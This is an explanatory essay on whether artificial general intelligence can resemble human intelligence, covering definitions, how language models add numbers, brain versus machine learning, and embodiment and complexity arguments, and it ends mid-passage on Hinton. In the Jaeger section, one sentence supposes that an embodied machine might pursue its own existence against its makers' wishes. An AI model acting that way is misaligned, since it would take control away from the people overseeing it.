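# Can artificial general intelligence resemble human intelligence?

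## What it means for a machine to resemble the human mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, and most definitions compare it with human ability. Human intelligence comes from evolution, a living body and a brain that learns throughout life. By contrast, today's most capable AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further with rewards. These networks consist of layers of simple computing units, with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units affect one another.

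In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its new Astra model might mean AGI had arrived or was imminent. The journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. Part of this dispute is about what the systems can do. Much of the rest is about which kind of likeness to people matters, which the usual terms don't specify.

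### Where the terms come from

The idea of a machine cleverer than its makers is older than the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Wilks (2019) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

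Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be much like a person. It would probably contain a vast artificial neural network with its own senses and means of acting, and it would be taught like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. Good declined to guess what later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, would be like.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the assumption of likeness to the human mind. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It might be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the word and defined it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.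 A superintelligent machine is called an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The term "AGI" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud wrote that such systems might copy the brain but did not have to, and expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence.

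The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper, through a book that Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the book's provisional title in about 2002 was "Real AI", and that he asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori, Legg and colleagues, dates the suggestion to 2001. The book defines AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. This definition does not compare the systems with people.

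So neither term began as a name for an artificial person. Breadth and level of ability also vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the early language models were broad but not very good. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". The later debate also requires a distinction between human-level AI, which performs as well as people by any method, and human-like AI, which resembles people in how it behaves, works internally or learns.

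### Four kinds of resemblance

"Human-like" can mean four kinds of resemblance. A machine resembles people in results if it does a task as well as they do. It resembles them in behaviour if it also makes the same errors, shows the same biases and takes longer over the problems they find hard. It resembles them in mechanism if it represents the problem and works through it internally in a similar way. It resembles them in learning history if it acquired the ability in a similar way, which for a person involves a body, a childhood and other people.

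Most definitions of AGI consider only results, which are the easiest to measure. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with the range found in a representative sample of adults. They deliberately measure what a system accomplishes and not how. Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence also scores only results, but without reference to people. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classify definitions of AGI by their assumptions and count the choice between outcomes and human-like processes among the most divisive. They object that leaving processes out is a judgement about what matters, since it excludes consciousness and childlike learning. But they also give a good reason for leaving them out. Whether a machine needs human-like processes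 to get human-like outcomes is an empirical question that a definition should not answer in advance.

Behaviour is often the only evidence of how a system works, but it is weak evidence. A programmer could make a calculator wait half a minute and occasionally drop a digit, as a person might, without making its internal workings any more human.

### One task: adding two numbers

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed judging machines by whether their typed answers could pass for a person's. In one imagined exchange, an interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person would make this error by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds. The delay and the mistake make the reply humanlike, whereas a calculator would give the correct sum at once but otherwise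 not resemble a person.

Language models match people on short sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from 2025 handle longer ones. The models added pairs of random numbers between 1 and 100 digits long, with a hundred pairs at each length, and were asked to give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually computed the sum with a short program.

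Two types of error account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways against the other, so that it adds 555555 + 123456 as if the second number were 1234560. This probably happens because software cuts text into tokens, short chunks that the network handles as single units, before the text enters the network. For GPT-5, it cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so it sometimes did better on a longer sum than on a shorter one, a pattern we would not expect from the way people learn column addition.

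The other type of error looks more familiar at first, because children also forget to carry. But the models' errors cluster where a column adds up to exactly 9 and they wrongly carry a 1, or to exactly 10 and they fail to carry, whereas the column in Turing's example adds up to 12. This is partly because a language model writes its answer from left to right and has to produce the leading digits first, while the school method runs from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives the example of 147 + 255. If a model looks only one column ahead, 4 + 5 makes 9 and seems to need no carry. But the units column carries a 1, which turns that 9 into a 10, so the answer should begin with 4 and not 3.

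There is also evidence that models represent the carry itself imprecisely. In models adding three or more numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a noisy continuous quantity that the network in effect rounds to a whole number, with rounding errors mostly near the thresholds. Bie and colleagues found that these borderline errors occur roughly independently. If each borderline column has an error probability of p, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and twenty borderline columns, that is about 67%. The contrast with people is based on how schools teach addition, not on measurements of human mistakes, so it is better supported for the three-digit rhythm than for the carries.

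*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 by running two computations in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other finds its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

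*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model represents a number as a set of positions on circles, each of which records the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. To add 6 and 8, it computes each remainder of the sum separately. Dividing by 2 leaves 0, and dividing by 5 or 10 leaves 4. The larger circles distinguish 14 from numbers such as 4 and 24, which leave the same three remainders. Only 28 units in one layer perform this addition, and the model uses the same units for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

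To check that the model uses this sum, the researchers copied the internal activity from a prompt such as "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer February. In the reverse test, activity copied from the August question into an addition prompt tended to yield 14 (or, oddly, 114). The account is incomplete, as the research company Goodfire acknowledges in its own summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Steering the answer by moving the positions on the circles worked only after the researchers had magnified the signal about tenfold. It is also uncertain how far the human mechanism differs. Many people estimate first when they add in their heads, human reports of mental steps are unreliable too, and nobody has a comparable wiring diagram of a person adding 36 and 59. It is safe to say, though, that these models do not carry out the written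 method that their explanations describe.

A child typically counts fingers and objects before learning written sums from a teacher, whereas the models learned arithmetic mainly from text.

### How brains learn and how developers train language models

A human brain contains roughly a hundred billion nerve cells, or neurons, and each connects to others through thousands of junctions called synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in how strongly synapses pass on signals. The simplest account is Hebb's rule, which says that a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The change in strength is Δw = η·x·y, where x and y are the activity of the two cells and η is a small number that sets how fast the strength changes. The rule is local, meaning that it uses only information present at the synapse.

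Hebb's rule alone cannot explain how the brain learns. Bostrom noted in 1998 that it would at least need a supplement in which reward guides the changes in connections, and neuroscientists still have no complete account. Genes also give the brain an initial structure, and evolution supplied the drives, such as hunger, pain, fear and attachment to other people, that make some outcomes rewarding. The brain learns while it acts, with no separate training period, and what a person does changes what that person experiences next.

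Training a language model begins with an enormous collection of text, which software splits into tokens. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this process produces grammar, a great deal of factual knowledge and, as a by-product, ways of adding numbers that no programmer wrote.

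Unlike Hebb's rule, backpropagation sends a precise error signal from the output back to every weight. Bostrom called it biologically unrealistic and doubted that real-world situations could supply such detailed feedback outside a few well-defined tasks. Text prediction turned out to be such a task, since the right answer is always the next word in the text.

In a second stage, the model produces whole answers, and each receives a score as reward, which replaces the known next token as the training signal. The score may come from a second network that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is closer to the reinforcement Good had in mind, except that developers choose the rewards, whereas evolution largely determined them in people.

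A model's weights mostly stay fixed after training. The model can use what is in the current conversation, and some products store notes for later, but changing the weights normally takes another round of training. People, by contrast, keep learning from experience, an ability that AI researchers call continual learning.

### Three views

Some philosophers and roboticists hold that general intelligence needs a living body. They think understanding and purpose grow out of an organism's need to keep itself alive by sensing and acting, so a system trained on recorded data lacks the basis for either, however well it performs.

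Others regard the human mind as a poor model for AI because it evolved under limits on energy, skull size and lifespan that do not apply to computers. They expect capable machines to work differently and see little reason to make them copy people.

Still others hold that the human mind is the right standard for AGI because it is the only general intelligence we know. Burnell and colleagues compare a system's results with those of humans, while some researchers also compare how it thinks and learns.

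## The view that general intelligence needs a living body

The strong form of this view is that no machine can be generally intelligent without a living body, or at least a body of some kind. The weak form is only that no machine can have human-like intelligence without one, which doesn't rule out a general intelligence quite unlike ours.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes the strong claim about life in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He thinks a robot body would not help, and he expects AGI, if anyone ever creates it, to come out of a biological laboratory. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev make the strong claim about bodies but not about life. They think an AGI has to deal with the physical world as well as with words, and that a robot could do that. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought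 that a body was necessary but life was not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to hold the weak claim. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, he argued that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body roughly like ours and an upbringing in a society roughly like ours.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, are harder to classify. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) they argue that no computer can have AGI, because nobody can write the mathematical model it would need. They cite the body as one reason human conversation is so hard to model, since people learn to talk while growing up in a world they can sense and act on. But they think anything with real intentions, not only something with our biology, could evolve to hold a convincing conversation, given enough time and environmental pressure.

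The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness probably depends on being alive, but he treats intelligence as a separate matter. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that whether intelligence requires consciousness is highly controversial. Most of the arguments below do not depend on the answer. Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and ask only whether machines can interpret texts and converse. Jaeger also has views on machine consciousness, but he defines agency broadly enough to include bacteria. Efimov and colleagues do mix the two questions, because they count conscious self-reflection as part of true intelligence, but their premise about physical interaction is the one relevant to this section.

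### Know-how that nobody can write down as rules

In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, as Brey (2001) recounts. Their programs solved problems by searching through possibilities step by step. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten their chess program in 35 moves. He thought the trouble went deeper than slow progress, and his argument runs roughly like this:

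1. A program applies definite steps to explicit facts.
2. In chess, translation and most everyday tasks, people pick out what matters without going through the alternatives.
3. To do the same, a program would need a rule for what matters. Since that depends on the situation, it would need another rule to recognise the situation, and so on without end.
4. So no program of this kind can match people at such tasks.

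Dreyfus supported premise 2 with examples from chess and perception. A good chess player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by things at the edge of awareness, before counting out moves. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People cannot help taking in the whole figure, but a machine that scanned the lines point by point would find them equal.

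In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Chess proved Papert right in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had thought this method, counting out, was hopeless. Premise 2 may well be true of people, but Deep Blue did not need the human skill to win.

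Translation is different because rule-based programs did fail at it. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI research, one that used logic to manipulate symbols and one that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Today's translation systems and language models come from the second school. Programmers don't give them rules for which words in a sentence are relevant to which others. Training adjusts the weights until the network picks out the relevant words well enough to predict the text, so the regress in premise 3 never starts.

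Dreyfus had partly allowed for this. He wrote that significant progress on the harder tasks would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He also granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain but run on ordinary digital chips. So Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would not produce fluent translation, but wrong about what digital computers could do.

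None of this affects the weak claim about human-like intelligence. In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned only in a footnote that the body might play a crucial role, and he declined to defend the idea there.

### Starting with simple robots

Brooks, who built robots at MIT, shared Dreyfus's distrust of programs that reason over symbols, but he drew an engineer's conclusion from it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued in effect that:

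1. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish and insects, whereas writing is only about five thousand years old.
2. So perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already do both.
3. The symbols in a program mean something only if sensing and acting connect them to the world.
4. So researchers should build complete robots that cope with real surroundings, and add further abilities on top.

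Brooks's robots worked in layers. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors with no central map in between, because the robot could always look again. Brooks called this using the world as its own model. His argument does not require the robot to be alive. Dietrich and colleagues cite him as a researcher who tried to give AI a goal other than replicating human intelligence.

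Language models have since acquired language and a good deal of reasoning without first being able to perceive or move, which counts against his inference that language must come last. His premise that perceiving and moving are hard has held up better, since robots still lag behind chatbots.

Brooks also predicted that researchers would not understand how to divide human-level intelligence into parts until they had practised on simpler creatures. Developers of language models avoided the problem by training one network as a whole. They have to look for its parts afterwards, as the work on how models add numbers showed, so this prediction has not clearly failed.

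Dreyfus did not think robots like these were enough. The title of his paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things first of all by using them. Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, and that nothing in those surroundings could take on new significance for them. Jaeger tries to explain where significance comes from.

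### Goals that come from staying alive

Jaeger starts from a list of what general intelligence includes. Reasoning, problem solving and learning are on it, and he thinks programmers can formalise these, at least in part. He adds common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Those four, he argues, are out of reach:

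1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals and working out what matters in an ill-defined situation.
2. Only a system that has to keep making itself in order to exist has goals of its own, and things matter only to a system that has such goals.
3. An algorithm does not make itself. People supply its goals, its data and the machine it runs on.
4. So no algorithm on present kinds of computer can be generally intelligent, however large it is.

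The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Jaeger explains with the example of a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The fats form a membrane, and proteins in the membrane control what passes in and out. This keeps the chemistry inside the cell within the narrow range where proteins, including the enzymes that run the metabolism, fold into working shapes. Each process helps to produce the others, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell that stops doing this dies, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, and the difference between food and poison matters to it. A program, by contrast, can be stored for years and then run exactly as before.

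Jaeger thinks a robot body would not change this. DNA codes for the enzymes that read DNA, so a cell has no separate software and hardware. Engineers keep the two separate in computers so that one machine can run many programs. If they put a program in a robot, they still have to attach the sensors and motors and decide how to encode the signals.

The program therefore stays in what Jaeger calls a small world, where every problem has a defined starting point, target and set of possible steps. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they first have to work out what the problem is. To do that with an algorithm, one would have to define which possibilities to search, which requires already knowing what is relevant. This extends Dreyfus's regress beyond hand-written rules to algorithms in general.

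Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Bruiger defines embodiment as depending on an environment, so that events matter to the system, and says no robot has it yet. Full autonomy and generality might require embodiment. But an embodied machine would pursue its own existence, perhaps against its makers' wishes, so it might be neither controllable nor useful.

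Premise 1 is partly a choice of definition. Burnell and colleagues use a definition of AGI based only on results, so a system that did everything people asked at a human level would count even if it never wanted anything. Dietrich and colleagues say that motivation is now widely accepted as an integral part of intelligence, but that in current AI the user or trainer provides it. If so, the person and the machine together have all the parts on Jaeger's list. He would have to show that a machine without its own goals performs worse, not just that it differs from an organism.

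Jaeger's own example makes that difficult. A bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins without first defining a space of possibilities, because evolution gave it a mechanism for this. Training might give a network such a mechanism too. Jaeger can answer that nothing matters to the network, but the network could still pick out the right things.

Another possible response is to simulate the body. Jaeger grants that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-making, and that researchers have known this since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing patterns. But he argues that any such simulation must leave something out. His claim relies on an argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that other scientists dispute. Even if the argument is sound, the missing part may have nothing to do with intelligence. Efimov and colleagues see no such barrier for robots. They define AGI as a robot's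 ability to achieve goals in four settings, which are verbal virtual, verbal physical, non-verbal virtual and non-verbal physical.

Jaeger wrote that algorithms beat people at well-defined tasks, including chess, complicated planning and mathematical proofs with many steps, so AI's recent successes in mathematics are not evidence against his view. But he also wrote that algorithms cannot compete with people where a task is ambiguous or calls for common sense, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. As forecasts of performance, these claims have held up poorly. By late 2026 language models can usually explain a pun when asked, and they turn vague requests into plans with steps that nobody specified. His prediction that a language model will never set its own goals has not been disproved, but he counts any goal that comes from training or instructions as external, so it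 is hard to think of anything a model could do that would prove him wrong.

### A system that no model can capture

Landgrebe and Smith made their fullest case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a collection of responses to the book, gives the argument in outline:

1. Human intelligence grew out of a complex world and serves to deal with it.
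2. Nobody can fully specify or simulate that world, or our behaviour in it, with mathematics.
3. A digital system can carry out only what mathematics can simulate.
4. So no digital system will ever have human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own make-up over time and behaves differently in different contexts. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) put most weight on a further property, non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time can differ from the average over many cases at once.

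They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 20 rounds, the average is about $265, while a gambler with ten wins and ten losses has about $35. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

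Machine learning also relies on averages, since training lowers the average loss over recorded examples. Developers can infer a model's future performance from a low average loss only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds in human life, since people and their circumstances keep changing. They give a similar answer to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem assumes a fixed function, and it does not show that training will find the right network.

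This does not show that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then the obstacle is that nobody knows those systems' rules, rather than non-ergodicity itself. A model may still work without a guarantee, and people also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But they are materialists, so they need to explain what the brain does that no machine could do.

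In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher, disputes a premise of the book not covered in the outline above, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport uses "emulation" for resemblance in mechanism and "simulation" for resemblance in results alone. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, which he also calls functional equivalence, and that because people differ in intelligence, AGI only has to fall within the human range.

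Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine could at best produce a partial emulation, as a weather forecast does of the weather. Rapaport thinks a partial model may be enough, because people act on partial models too. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, whereas Rapaport asks whether they would have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. By Waymo's own figures, its driverless taxis already cause fewer injuries per mile than people do, although they operate only in areas the company has mapped.

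Rapaport also denies that anyone has proved artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof like Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that known methods fail to model complex systems, but they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman for the claim that no future method could succeed. The textbook they cite on complex systems even describes such systems as algorithmic.

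A different objection rests on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and of the brain's surroundings. That is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of anyone's brain, but it doesn't prevent a machine from getting similar results in another way. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path and could not forecast an open environment, but these limits apply to people too.

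In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith made predictions about conversation that were specific enough to check. They held that an AGI must be able to converse on an open-ended range of topics and that no machine could do so. They argued that there could never be enough training data, because conversations vary as much as human culture does and speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. Their example was "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall". Two British tourists would mean places in France, but two truck drivers from Oklahoma would mean Paris, Texas, and Abbeville, Louisiana.

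The chatbots of the time gave bland replies and lost track of the conversation, and GPT-2, an early language model, correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test. Landgrebe and Smith called it "magical thinking" to expect proper use of language to emerge from more storage and computing power. They predicted that most people would quickly sense they were talking to a machine.

That prediction has failed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and the model was playing a role, but models can now also hold long conversations on almost any subject and work out from a mention of Interstate 49 which Paris the speaker means. Much of this improvement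 came from more data and computing power, together with further training on human ratings. According to Rapaport, the 2022 book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so its authors now have to deny that the models have mastered it.

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith turned to the tests that developers rely on. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after auditing 138 that a strong model often failed. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On a successor built from non-public code, leading models scored about 23% at its release, against more than 70% on the old test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder, and that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible. Some of the flawed tests also rejected correct solutions,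 which made the models look worse than they were.

Landgrebe and Smith now predict that constantly renewed problems, kept out of the training data, will show that machines cannot handle sequences of text they have not met before. This is already false as a general claim, because AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that their argument concerns open environments, whereas mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations capture. They also say that machines will not acquire practical intelligence, the skill that guides most of what people do without conscious thought, because nobody could ever supply the data to train it. Engineers already train robots on recordings of people guiding the robots through physical tasks, so some such data exists, though perhaps not enough to give a robot a person's everyday competence.

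## The view that the human mind is a poor model for AI

Researchers who hold this view mostly accept that machines can become generally intelligent. They predict that capable AI will work differently from us, and they advise developers to stop treating the human mind as the goal. Either the prediction or the advice could be right without the other. For example, a company that makes AI companions for lonely people might have good reason to make them humanlike, even if most AI turns out quite different.

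### A recent layer on an old brain

In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) defend both the forecast and the advice. They define AGI as non-biological capacities to achieve complex goals autonomously and efficiently in a wide range of environments, a definition that doesn't mention people.

Korteling and colleagues argue that for more than a billion years, nervous systems evolved to keep bodies alive, to perceive and to move. Calculation, logic and conceptual thought are probably less than 100,000 years old and had to evolve from the existing machinery. They call these newer abilities a "thin layer" and conclude that people are probably less clever than they think. Humans look brilliant beside other animals, but no known physical law prevents a machine from far surpassing human intelligence. Brooks used much the same history to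 argue that AI research should begin with perceiving and moving. Korteling and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that machines are most useful for the kinds of calculation, logic and conceptual thought that people do worst.

Some of the human mind's weaknesses are easy to notice. According to a figure from the physicist Max Tegmark, people consciously process only about 10 to 50 bits of information a second. That is about two to ten random letters of the alphabet, at 4.7 bits each. People can attend to only one demanding task at a time, and they lose knowledge faster than physical skills.

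Psychologists have also described more than 200 cognitive biases, systematic tendencies to misjudge. Anchoring, for instance, pulls an estimate towards a number the person saw beforehand. Korteling and colleagues trace some biases to the way nerve cells work. In lateral inhibition, an active cell dampens its neighbours, which exaggerates contrasts and helps us see edges. They suggest that similar exaggeration distorts our judgement when we must weigh evidence exactly. Other biases may come from habits that suited small bands of hunter-gatherers, such as copying everyone else.

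The step from nerve cells to bad decisions is the weakest part of this account. Korteling and colleagues don't show that lateral inhibition causes any particular error in reasoning, and the age of an ability does not settle how good it is. They are on firmer ground with the measured limits themselves, and with five differences in hardware that they list, following Bostrom:

| | Human brain | Digital system |
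|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | Almost the speed of light |
| Learned skills | Stay in the brain that learned them | Engineers can copy them to similar systems |
| Communication | Language and gestures | Direct connection |
| Expansion | Hardly possible | Engineers can add memory, processors and data |
| Energy use | Less than a light bulb | Enough for a village, in a supercomputer of comparable performance |

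A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes about 8 milliseconds to cover one metre. Light covers 2,500 kilometres in that time. This difference overstates the machine's advantage in thinking speed, because a language model has to send each token through all its layers before it can produce the next one. The brain is more energy-efficient, by a factor of millions according to Korteling and colleagues, but their comparison dates from 2011 and depends on how one counts the brain's computations.

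Korteling and colleagues conclude that an AGI would have very different strengths and weaknesses from ours, unless its developers deliberately made it worse at what it does best. Today's models fit this general claim. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, points out that one skill in a person often predicts others like it, whereas an AI system can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. Korteling and colleagues argue that a person working with a machine that has different weaknesses will probably make better decisions than one whose machine shares human biases, though the person may need training to work with it.

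### Intelligence shaped by limits

Human limits may also explain what people are good at. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that our minds suit problems with three constraints: little time to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain.

People have to learn from little data. To survive, they must learn to recognise a tiger from far fewer than thousands of examples, and even a long life holds less than a million hours of experience. They therefore depend on strong inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that steers a learner towards a conclusion, and unlike a cognitive bias it need not cause errors. Evolution gave people many of these biases. AI developers can often collect more data instead of relying on strong biases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned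 from over 400 billion tokens. If each token were a word, a person talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to say them all.

Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A short booklet can explain the method. A machine with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end. Go experts have called some moves by AI systems alien because they could not identify an intermediate goal behind them.

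People cannot copy their knowledge directly, so they need language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. A Go player, for example, can learn from games that earlier generations recorded and discussed. AI systems might not need these if engineers can transfer data or the state of a computation from one machine to another.

Griffiths uses a theory called rational metareasoning to make the point about computation precise. An ordinary rational agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value. A metareasoner also chooses which computation c to carry out, so as to maximise

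maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c),

where E_c[u(a)] is the value of action a as estimated by computation c. Suppose a rough guess leads to a decision worth 90 and costs 1, while a full calculation leads to a decision worth 95 and costs 10. The guess is better, by 89 to 85. If computation were a hundred times cheaper, the guess would come to 89.99 and the calculation to 94.9, so the calculation would be better. The same principle recommends a shortcut to a person and an exact method to a machine.

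Griffiths acknowledges that this argument is conditional. A machine that faces all three limits might well resemble us, such as a space probe that has little power and a slow link to Earth and must make its own decisions. Machines that face only some of the limits may need only some of our traits. A program that has to adapt to a new customer needs to learn from a few examples, and a self-driving car has to decide quickly. Computation also costs money, so developers of language models have reason to look for shortcuts.

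### Knowledge that machines can copy

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, long believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he changed his mind when he realised how well digital systems can share what they learn.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, distinguishes mortal from immortal computation. A brain is mortal because its knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware and is lost when that hardware dies. Engineers could build computers like this too, using analog circuits that need very little power. But such a machine could pass on its knowledge only by having another imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Immortal computation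 runs on digital hardware, which uses more energy and requires precise manufacturing, but the same network can run on any number of machines, and its weights survive the loss of any of them.

This also changes how a system can learn. Developers can give N copies of a network different data, let each copy work out how it would change its weights, and then apply the average change to all of them:

w ← w + (Δw₁ + … + Δw_N)/N.

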